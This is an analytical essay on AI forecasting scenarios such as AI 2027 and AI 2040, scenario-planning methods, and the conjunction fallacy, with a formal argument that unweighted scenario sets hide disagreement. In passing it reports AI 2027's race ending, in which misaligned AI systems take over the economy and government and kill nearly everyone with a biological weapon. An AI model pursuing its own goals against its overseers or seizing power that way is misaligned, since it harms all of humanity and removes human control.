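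The authors wrote the "race" ending first by asking what would probably happen next, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For that ending they asked what would have to happen for things to go well, which is closer to planning than to forecasting. According to their notes, it was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation".

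The two endings don't represent the disagreement over timelines, because both have superhuman AI in 2027 and a takeoff within months. They differ in what a committee decides that autumn. Neither fits the view of someone who expects the same technology in 2040.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as the authors' best guess and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. It also calls the scenario one of many possible futures, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The authors say that the scenario is not a recommendation and that they hope it does not come true. Kokotajlo's statements at the time varied in strength. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes him as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". On a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, he said that the real future would probably differ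 from the scenario in many ways, and that this was just the one that seemed most likely to the authors. The statement in The Star sounds like a point forecast, and many readers took the whole scenario as one.

The authors also asked readers to challenge the story and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They reasoned that making concrete predictions, and having other people disagree publicly, would let everyone judge years later who had been right.

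### Best guesses and explorations

Herman Kahn, a physicist and military strategist at RAND, took the word "scenario" from the film industry in the 1950s. He used it for invented sequences of events through which a nuclear war might start and escalate. Nobody had data on such wars, so he wrote out the steps to find where a decision could change the result. Kahn and Anthony Wiener applied the method to society at large in *The Year 2000* (1967), which describes a "surprise-free" world and several variations on it.

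Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, before Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, his team described to Shell's managers how the price of oil could rise sharply. Wack explained his approach in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), an article in Harvard Business Review. He saw little value in scenarios that only attach different numbers to an obvious uncertainty, such as a high and a low oil price. He wanted managers to understand the forces behind the price, and to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain.

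Kahn's surprise-free world and Wack's alternatives illustrate two purposes for scenarios. A best-guess scenario describes the path its writers consider most likely, so events can prove them wrong. In an exploratory scenario, the writers claim only that the path is possible and worth thinking about, so they aren't wrong if it never happens. *AI 2027* is a best guess. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says its scenarios are meant to clarify how assumptions about AI lead to different policy problems, rather than to predict one outcome.

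Readers can't reliably tell from a story itself whether it is a forecast or one of a set of scenarios. The Brussels scenarios also have dates and invented companies, and a reader who saw only one might take it for a forecast.

Exploratory scenarios need to come in sets, because a single one shows little of the range of possible futures. Some sets are deliberately small. For example, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, published two "plausible futures" to widen the discussion of where AI could lead, without claiming that the future must resemble one of them.

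A scenario set meant to represent a disagreement should also have good coverage, meaning that everyone in the dispute can find the future they expect in it. The scenarios should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one must come true. Otherwise, people can't divide 100% probability among them without counting some futures twice or leaving some out.

### Crossing axes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* organises its scenarios around two questions. One is whether automated research quickly leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or whether progress is gradual and produces narrower systems. The other is whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each of the five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff) has two endings.

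Two questions with two answers each give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination and differ in something other than the axes. In both Diplomacy and Arms Race, for instance, the centre assumes that the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year. The two scenarios differ in what governments do.

The axes are a simplified guide to a much larger scheme. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. Its staff kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United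 States, the European Union and China.

The staff then formed all 512 combinations and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They list four rules:

- Nobody is a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors, while the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is a multilateral agreement.
- The US and China do not both start large national projects to win an AI race unless AI research has been automated.
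- If AI research has not been automated, the set leaves out cases where alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals) is unsolved, because it matters less there.
- Powerful models that anyone can download appear only in futures where people misuse them on a large scale.

The first rule concerns three factors and removes one of their eight combinations. The second and third together concern three other factors and leave five of eight combinations. The last concerns two more factors and leaves three of their four combinations. No rule covers the ninth factor, whether AI agents are economically useful. The rules therefore leave 7 × 5 × 3 × 2, or 210, of the 512 possible combinations. The staff reduced these to about ten stories, a much larger proportional cut, by grouping similar ones and deciding which futures policymakers most needed to see.

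The method's main advantage is that it can produce futures nobody has argued for. A forecaster's view can appear even if nobody involved argues for it, as long as it matches some combination of answers. The centre asked 20 outside experts for comments, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and deliberately left out people employed in the AI industry. That excluded some of the people most open to explosive growth, but the Takeoff scenario still covers that possibility.

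The rules also remove futures that some forecasters take seriously. The first rule was meant to exclude a contradiction, since an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. Taken literally, it also excludes every world in which China pulls clearly ahead without a treaty. If a Chinese company is a year ahead, there is a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China because it is behind. The second rule excludes worlds in which governments race before AI has automated research, because they expect it to.

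The centre says it left out a future in which downloadable models cause no large-scale harm "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse were more useful for policy and the centre wanted to keep the number of stories manageable. The set is therefore not exhaustive, and the missing future may be fairly probable. The omission is reasonable in an exploratory set. It would have been a serious flaw if the centre had asked experts to assign probabilities, an option it considered and rejected.

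The endings within a scenario exclude each other more reliably. Plateau splits in 2027, when the leading company finishes a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the first ending, the new agent is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and a period of slow, useful progress follows. In the second, the agent works. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking leads governments to ban the publication of large models. Only one ending can happen, because the training run can't both disappoint and succeed.

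That split also ties the result of the training run to the amount of hacking. The run could succeed without a wave of hacking, or disappoint while hackers do serious damage with older models, and neither ending describes those cases. The name "Plateau" also becomes misleading, because the scenario's summary has AI hitting technical limits, yet in the second ending a larger training run gets past them. Someone who believes that scaling will soon stop working would accept only the first ending, and a forecaster asked simply about "Plateau" might not realise that it includes the second.

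The set distinguishes people who disagree about the next few years better than people who disagree about the long run. Plateau ends in 2029, and the longest scenarios run to about 2032. Erdil, who expects advanced AI to take decades, would probably choose one of the slower scenarios, and so would someone who thinks it will never arrive. The AI Futures authors disagreed most in August about the long tail, which falls after every scenario ends.

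### A future for each camp

Another way to build a set is to start with the people who disagree and describe the future each group expects. Sarma and colleagues sort the AI forecasting field into three archetypes and trace its disagreements to three cruxes, questions whose answers would change what a person concludes. The capability crux is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough or AI will need new designs. The diffusion crux is how quickly AI will transform the economy and society, and the takeoff crux is how quickly its capabilities will grow.

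The camps represent views that people actually hold. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools work well. Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra all gave RAND feedback on its report, so people with very different views could object to how it described them.

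A set built from camps covers the best-known positions, and people committed to each position can correct a scenario that misrepresents it. But the set can miss people who combine answers in unusual ways. If each of the three cruxes had just two answers, there would be eight combinations, and three archetypes could represent at most three. In one of the eight, current methods suffice and capabilities then rise very fast, but businesses take decades to change. Many people in Karger's survey seem to hold something like this view, since they expected only modest economic growth even after rapid AI progress.

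A set built from the camps' opinions also misses futures that no camp has thought of. Forecasters who disagree can still share a blind spot, as FutureSearch's record of their forecasts shifting together suggests. A set built by crossing axes could include the missing future by accident.

The camps' futures also don't necessarily exclude one another. AI could behave like a normal technology until 2035, with slow adoption and human control, and then automate AI research within a year. Narayanan would have been right until 2035, and Kokotajlo right about what came after. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project announced a joint text on the common ground between the two positions. Such overlap is good for the discussion but awkward for a scenario set, because one outcome could match two scenarios. Giving each scenario a deadline would help, since "AI research is not automated by 2030" and "AI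 research is automated by 2030" can't both be true.

A scenario set can also wrongly suggest that each camp believes in only one future. Kokotajlo's camp has a story about 2027, but his own forecasts leave room for much later dates. If a set assigns the early scenario to him and the late one to a sceptic, both appear to rule out futures they only consider less likely.

RAND's description of the camps calls for some caution because GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the report's drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Its facts are worth checking against the original sources. The survey medians it gives for high-level machine intelligence and full automation match those in the survey paper by Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues. A summary of what a whole camp believes is harder to verify than a date because no single passage in the literature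 can confirm it.

### Cutting one variable into bands

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, takes a simpler approach in its 2026 work on AI trajectories to 2030. It describes four possible trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows down, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the same four.

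Cutting one variable into bands is the easiest way to make a set of scenarios exclusive and exhaustive. Any pace of progress falls into one of the four bands if the boundaries are numbers. For example, if the recent pace is 1, anything below 0.1 could be called a stall, 0.1 to 0.8 a slowdown, 0.8 to 1.2 a continuation, and anything higher an acceleration. If the bands were defined only in words, two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether progress had slowed.

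They would also need to agree on what to measure. If progress stops for two years and then runs at double the old pace for two, the four-year average equals the old pace. By that measure AI progress has "continued", though people living through those years probably wouldn't have described them that way. Measuring only the last year would put the same history in the top band.

A set of scenarios organized by the pace of AI has a place for everyone with a view about that pace, but it leaves out the reasons for their views. "Stall", for example, covers a world where developers run out of useful data, one where investors lose patience and one where governments ban large training runs. The people who expect these things disagree about technology and politics, and they would look for different warning signs.

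The outcomes within a band can differ even more. Both endings of *AI 2027* belong under "accelerate", although people survive in only one. Diplomacy and Arms Race could easily fall in the same band. A set based on pace therefore suits questions about capabilities much better than questions about war or the distribution of power.

Karger's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were bands too. They suited his survey because respondents could spread their probabilities over them without first accepting a theory of how AI develops. Writing about Shell, Wack warned that many managers given three scenarios along one dimension would treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD's set has no middle scenario, but readers could easily treat "continue" as the forecast, since it sounds like what happens if nothing changes.

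The set also stops at 2030, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2050, like the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, might both choose "continue" and agree about everything the set covers.

### Why *AI 2040* is not part of a set

The AI Futures Project is well placed to write a set of scenarios about timelines, since its members use the same model but publish different dates. Kokotajlo promised several scenarios in November 2025, but the group has not published them. Its posts from the end of December 2025 to October 2026 include revised forecasts, proposals for regulation and a piece by Steven Veld about superhuman AIs competing for control. The only big scenario it released in that time was *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

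The scenario's later date comes from a political decision, although its title suggests a slower version of *AI 2027*. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without the agreement, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. Under it, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The two countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down.

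Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present *AI 2040* as what they think should happen, not what they think will happen, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. The companies in the scenario know how to go faster than they do after 2029, so it doesn't represent the view that AI will take until 2040 because the technology is hard. A scale of pace would still put those years in the same band as a technical plateau.

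The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains conditional forecasts. It presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. The authors can believe that the deal would have these effects and still think that governments will probably never agree to it. If no deal happens, events won't show whether they were right about its effects.

They chose a story to test their own proposal. They argue that most AI policies seem less workable once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success. The writer has to say who agrees to what, in which order, and what the opponents do in the meantime. *AI 2027* showed steps that a median forecast would have left out, and the authors hoped a story would do the same for a plan.

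They also compare Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which they describe as the main ways the US could respond to superintelligence. As with a set of timelines, one can ask whether this set of choices leaves out any important possibilities. In the comments on the announcement, a reader, Tóth Csaba, pointed out that it omits a government takeover of the AI companies. He thought the government had both the legal means and strong political motives to do this.

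The amount of work may be one reason the promised scenarios haven't appeared. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*, and was unsure afterwards whether to begin another scenario because "these megaprojects take so much time". The Centre for Future Generations produced ten endings in about eight months, each a few pages long. At the AI Futures Project's level of detail, one team could spend a decade on a set of ten, and much of it would be out of date before they finished.

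## Why does a detailed scenario seem likelier than it is?

The detail that makes scenarios slow to write also makes them less likely to come true, because every event an author adds is another thing that has to happen. The probability of a story with steps A, B and C is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and longer stories continue the pattern. Suppose each step is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. A story with ten such steps has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and one with twenty has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The steps don't have to be independent, since each 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

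A reader may find nothing to object to in any single step of the ten-step story, but the whole story will probably not happen. It can still be the most likely single path, so an author could sincerely call it a best guess and also bet against it. The first step has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 9% chance that the first happens and the second fails, and the later failures are less likely still. The full story has a 35% chance of happening. None of the ten ways to fail comes close to that, but together they add up to 65%.

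Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a story too uneventful. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave such an event out. But *AI 2027* covers about five years, and the chance of sixty months without one is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. Lifland thinks he and his co-authors should perhaps have included more strange events, though any particular one is very unlikely and would have given critics something to attack.

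### The conjunction experiments

People often break the rule above when they judge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied the "conjunction fallacy", in which someone judges "A and B" more probable than B alone. This can't be right, because B happens whenever A and B both happen.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer. The two psychologists explain this by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better, even though it also makes the description less likely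 to be true.

Doctors also made this error when judging medical cases. The researchers gave 103 doctors short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked the rare symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

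The events in a scenario are usually linked because one causes another. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of such links by asking students about "Mr. F.", a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% made the error of judging it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. For another 90 students, the researchers changed the combined option so that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same as before, but only 29% made the error. Age helps explain a heart attack only if both facts are about the same man.

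The experiments closest to AI forecasting used very short scenarios. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of several events in 1983. In July, 115 participants in an international forecasting congress in Istanbul did the same. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. In each experiment, one group estimated the chance of an outcome alone, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high answers.

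| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

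The forecasters gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability of the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are. This conditional probability can be high even when the cause is improbable. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a break 40% of the time, the probability of both would be 0.4%. Someone who starts from 40% and adjusts downwards may easily stop too soon. A long scenario encourages the same mistake, because readers judge each step while imagining that all the earlier ones happened.

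In another experiment, 171 students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. When the researchers added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. They found that a motive or cause has this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely by itself and doesn't come to mind at once. The theft of the American model in *AI 2027* probably meets all three conditions. It explains why the race is so close, and Kokotajlo considers it quite plausible, but many readers would not have thought of it themselves.

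Some psychologists doubt that the participants were making a logical error. A person who sees "bank teller" listed next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. Wording does matter, since people make far fewer errors when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. But the doctors seem to have understood the question as intended. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one. The Istanbul result is harder to explain by wording, because each forecaster saw only one version and so couldn't compare the two. Readers of a published scenario usually see only one version too.

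The Istanbul experiment doesn't show how much detail inflates the probability people assign to an AI scenario. Its probabilities were all below 1%, and few people have a good sense of the difference between 1 in 700 and 1 in 200. If a scenario's true probability is 20%, detail might inflate a reader's estimate by much less than a factor of three.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a second way in which scenarios mislead. A sequence of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. This can make a long AGI timeline seem less likely than it is. The delay could come from a war over chips, a treaty, a collapse in investment or an unforeseen technical obstacle. None of these alone makes a convincing story, but together they may be more probable than a smooth path to early AGI. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating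 the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Does imagining more futures help?

Consultants who run scenario workshops for businesses promise, roughly, that reading about several futures will keep people from believing too strongly in a single vivid one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts as part of the long study behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

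In the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), Tetlock had the experts think through many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. Quebec might secede and the rest of the country hold together, or Alberta might drift towards the United States. The experts found each path more believable as they worked through it, but didn't lower their probabilities for the others.

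LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect was stronger when the scenarios were more detailed and when they described change rather than the status quo. It was also stronger among specialists than among well-informed people from other fields. It was strongest among the specialists Tetlock calls "foxes", who consider many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters in the rest of his study than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, but the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them from this effect.

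Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% would not restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert starts with a 50% chance that Canada stays together and 25% for each of two kinds of break-up. After the exercise, these become 58%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance that Canada stays together is now 37%. The expert now considers a break-up more likely without having learned anything new about Canada. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, LeCompte writes, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

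The inconsistent totals are better established than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 158% is a mistake whatever the outcome. According to Econlib, the exercise made experts less accurate by leading them to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for lower accuracy limited. Two exercises with one outcome each can't show much about accuracy, because an expert who gave a break-up of Canada a 30% chance wasn't necessarily wrong when it didn't happen.

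Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, thought the same effect could be useful. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he argued that people are usually too confident in the future they expect, and that scenarios could counteract this by making the alternatives feel more real. That may help a manager who has considered only one future. But it makes forecasts less confident even when they weren't overconfident, and Tetlock's foxes had less overconfidence to correct.

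Later work gives only indirect evidence that imagining scenarios improves forecasts. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments and trained some of its participants for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes the training as a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases. Some forecasters learned to develop scenarios by examining assumptions, identifying the forces at work and considering best and worst cases. They also learned to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken. But other forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning instead, so the training's overall success doesn't show that imagining scenarios made anyone more accurate.

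### Right in outline, wrong in detail

The multiplication at the start of this section gives the chance that every detail of a scenario comes true, but its writers may be claiming much less. A scenario represents a range of similar futures, so its probability is their combined probability.

Lifland defended *AI 2027* on AXRP by saying that he and his co-authors chose what they considered most likely for the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI's goals match its developers' intentions. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalls thinking that the one they chose was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Any other specific goal would have been unlikely too. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the real future will also be full of unlikely details.

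A step in a scenario can be more likely than the detail that leads to it, because the step could also happen in other ways. Suppose the theft of the American model has a 70% chance of success, and a successful theft makes the race between the US and China close. If the theft fails, Chinese companies still have a 50% chance of catching up by themselves and making the race close. The probability of a close race is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. If the rest of the story needs only a close race, a critic who multiplied the story's probability by 70% at this step would be too harsh.

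The defence therefore works when the later steps would still happen if the detail were different. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland thinks the weapon hardly matters, because by then AI systems with their own goals run the economy and the government and could get rid of people in other ways. Someone who accepts this can reject the biological weapon and still believe the rest of the ending.

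The more hopeful ending depends much more on one detail, that researchers make the AI safe during a slowdown of only a few months. Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a version that would still end well if the work took longer, but he says they had trouble finding a realistic one because it required geopolitical conditions they couldn't make plausible. If the problem takes two years instead of a few months, a reader can't just change the date and keep the ending.

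Even an outline combines several claims, and four main steps that are each 70% likely given the earlier ones have a joint probability of 24%. Authors can also stretch the family of similar futures after the fact until it includes whatever happened. According to LeCompte, Tetlock's experts often defended failed forecasts by saying they had been right about everything except the timing, or that the event had nearly happened. Almost any scenario could be defended that way. The defence is much stronger if the authors say in advance which steps matter and how different the future could be before they would call the scenario wrong.

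### How people read *AI 2027*

The most prominent detail of *AI 2027* was the year in its title, but not everyone who wrote it considered 2027 the best central estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's later reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025. Lifland had helped write a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives about four years before his own median.

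The scenario's 2027 date was partly a matter of timing. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when writing began, and that by publication basically all the authors still considered it one of the most likely years. They could easily adjust the story's figures for computing power, but moving AGI to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have meant rewriting much of the text. A scenario's date may stay the same even after a forecaster's median changes, because so many other events in the story depend on it.

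Lifland says he and his coauthors wrote two endings partly because they worried about seeming too sure of themselves, but both endings have superhuman AI in 2027.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer, at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. Anyone who had taken the title as a prediction could read this as a retreat. On 22 November, he and his colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their mode, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

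The note did not prevent further misunderstandings. After the group released a new forecasting model at the end of December, Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", and the Daily Mirror promised readers that an expert would reveal "exactly how long is left". Nobody at the project had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. In the story, the AI kills people in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

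The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 that Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied it was confident about 2027, and that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". It also admitted not displaying its old medians or its new mode very prominently. To reduce confusion between its members' views, it changed the new model's website to open with a forecast based on Kokotajlo's inputs instead of Lifland's.

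Even careful reporting contained errors. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the authors had considered most likely, and mentioned Kokotajlo's uncertainty. But it presented his November post as an explanation of a model that the group didn't publish until December. The delay of about three years it reported was based on mismatched figures, though it was close to the real change in the authors' medians for AGI, about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. The phrase "doom timeline" in the headline was more misleading, because it suggested that the group had set a date for the end of humanity and then postponed it.

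Vivid detail can also make a scenario less believable. The Independent quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Lifland told AXRP that the authors chose a story partly because it would feel more real than an abstract argument and reach more people. The headlines suggest that it did, but they can't show how likely readers thought the story was. Measuring that would require asking one group of readers about the full scenario and another about its outcome alone, as the researchers did in Istanbul.

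## What does a scenario set miss when people disagree about probabilities?

A scenario set describes several futures, so it avoids some of the false confidence that a single detailed story can create. But if it omits how likely each future is, two people can accept every scenario as possible and still expect very different things.

### The formal argument

Let Ω be the set of all possible worlds. A scenario set divides Ω into n scenarios, S₁ to Sₙ, so that each world belongs to exactly one. Forecaster i's probability function, P_i, assigns a probability to every event. The forecaster gives scenario k the weight P_i(S_k), the total probability of the worlds in it. Each forecaster's weights add up to 100%.

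Without the weights, a reader can learn only which scenarios a forecaster accepts as possible. This list is

R(P_i) = {S_k : P_i(S_k) > 0}

Suppose a scenario set lists every scenario that a forecaster gives a probability above zero. Two forecasters who both give every scenario some probability then have the same set, even if their probabilities are very different. With three scenarios, one forecaster could give them 98%, 1% and 1%, and the other 1%, 1% and 98%.

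In a set of n scenarios, each person has n weights, but the last one follows from the others because they add up to 100%. A set that leaves out the weights therefore loses n − 1 numbers per person, or 180 numbers for 20 experts and ten scenarios.

A scenario set without probabilities can't show how two forecasters disagree when both consider every scenario possible, and this problem is hard to avoid. Dividing the future into more scenarios doesn't help as long as both forecasters still give each one some probability, and it increases the number of missing probabilities. Listing only the scenarios that a forecaster considers at least 5% likely doesn't help much either. Two forecasters who give a scenario 4% and 6% would then seem to disagree, while two who give it 6% and 90% would seem to agree.

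A scenario set lists possible futures but leaves out how probable each person thinks they are. Isaac Levi's sets of probability functions keep this information, because each function assigns its own probabilities to the futures.

### Three pairs of forecasters

Suppose a set has three scenarios, in which a milestone arrives by the end of 2030, between 2031 and 2045, or later or never. The table shows the probability that each of six forecasters gives each scenario. The medians are calculated by spreading each forecaster's probability for the middle scenario evenly over its 15 years.

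| Forecaster | By 2030 | 2031–2045 | Later or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2030 or earlier |
| B | 10% | 30% | 60% | After 2045, or never |
| C | 45% | 10% | 45% | Mid-2038 |
| D | 10% | 80% | 10% | Mid-2038 |
| E | 40% | 40% | 20% | Late 2034 |
| F | 40% | 40% | 20% | Late 2034 |

A and B agree that the same three scenarios are possible, but A thinks early arrival is six times as likely as late arrival, while B thinks late arrival is six times as likely as early arrival. The scenario set doesn't show this disagreement, though even a single forecast date from each of them would.

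C and D use the same scenario set and have the same median, mid-2038. Halfway through the middle period, the cumulative probability is 45% + 5% = 50% for C and 10% + 40% = 50% for D. Yet D is fairly confident that the milestone will arrive in that period, while C gives it only a 10% chance, so C's median falls in the scenario C considers least likely. The linear pool of A and B, which gives the three scenarios 35%, 30% and 35%, also has the same median.

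E and F have the same weights, and let's assume they also agree on the probability of arrival in each year. If AI arrives early, E expects the cause to be a leading company automating its own AI research. F thinks no company could do that by 2030 and instead expects the cause to be a small laboratory that discovers and publishes a much cheaper way to train AI. This difference doesn't appear in their medians or their full distributions over dates, only in their descriptions of how early arrival would happen.

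| What the forecasters publish | A and B | C and D | E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Different | Same | Same |
| Distribution over dates | Different | Different | Same |
| The three scenarios, without weights | Same | Same | Same |
| The three scenarios, with weights | Different | Different | Same |
| Four scenarios, with early arrival split by cause, without weights | Same | Same | Different |
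| The same four scenarios, with weights | Different | Different | Different |

The fifth row lists E and F as "different" only because each rules out the other's explanation. Suppose instead that E splits the 40% for early arrival into 38% for automated research and 2% for the small laboratory, and F does the reverse. They would then accept the same four scenarios, and only the weights would show their disagreement. A scenario set can include a cause that a distribution over dates leaves out, but without weights it doesn't show how likely anyone thinks that cause is.

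### How readers fill in the weights

Readers who want to know what to expect have to supply the missing weights themselves. A simple way is to treat the scenarios as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the set is divided. With the three scenarios above, early arrival gets 33%. It gets 50% if it is split into E's version and F's version, or 25% if "later or never" is split into "later" and "never" instead. A reader's forecast of early arrival could therefore double, from 25% to 50%, without any new information about AI.

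Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people's probability estimates leaned towards an equal split across whichever categories the questioner listed.

Other readers assume that the truth lies in the middle, as Pierre Wack warned managers would. In *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, Belshaw summarises a long post by Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides by saying that, "as ever", AI is likely to fall somewhere between normal technology and "the singularity", a complete break with the past. But O'Reilly and Loukides write that they "don't believe in predicting the future". Belshaw's summary turned their exploration of possible futures into a forecast that gave most of the weight to the middle.

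Readers who give the first and last of the three scenarios equal weight will infer a median of mid-2038, whatever weight they give the middle one. That date is neither A's median nor B's. It is the median of their linear pool only because their weights mirror each other. If another person with A's views joined them, the pool's median would move to spring 2034, but the scenario set and the date readers inferred from it would stay the same.

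### Is rejecting a future just giving it a low probability?

The argument so far treats rejecting a future as different from giving it a low probability. A Bayesian, someone who expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, can object that the two differ only in degree. When people say something won't happen, they usually mean its probability is tiny.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Even odds of one in a billion, by contrast, can reach even odds after about 30 independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised never giving a probability of zero to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to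 the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The Bayesian objection strengthens the formal argument. If every forecaster follows Lindley's advice, they all give every scenario a nonzero probability, so a scenario set without weights cannot distinguish between any two of them.

The reply to the objection is that people can't give a probability, even a low one, to something they have never thought of. Economists call this unawareness. A list of scenarios doesn't show whether a missing possibility was considered. For example, *AI 2040* omits a government takeover of the AI companies, perhaps because the possibility was dismissed or perhaps because nobody thought of it.

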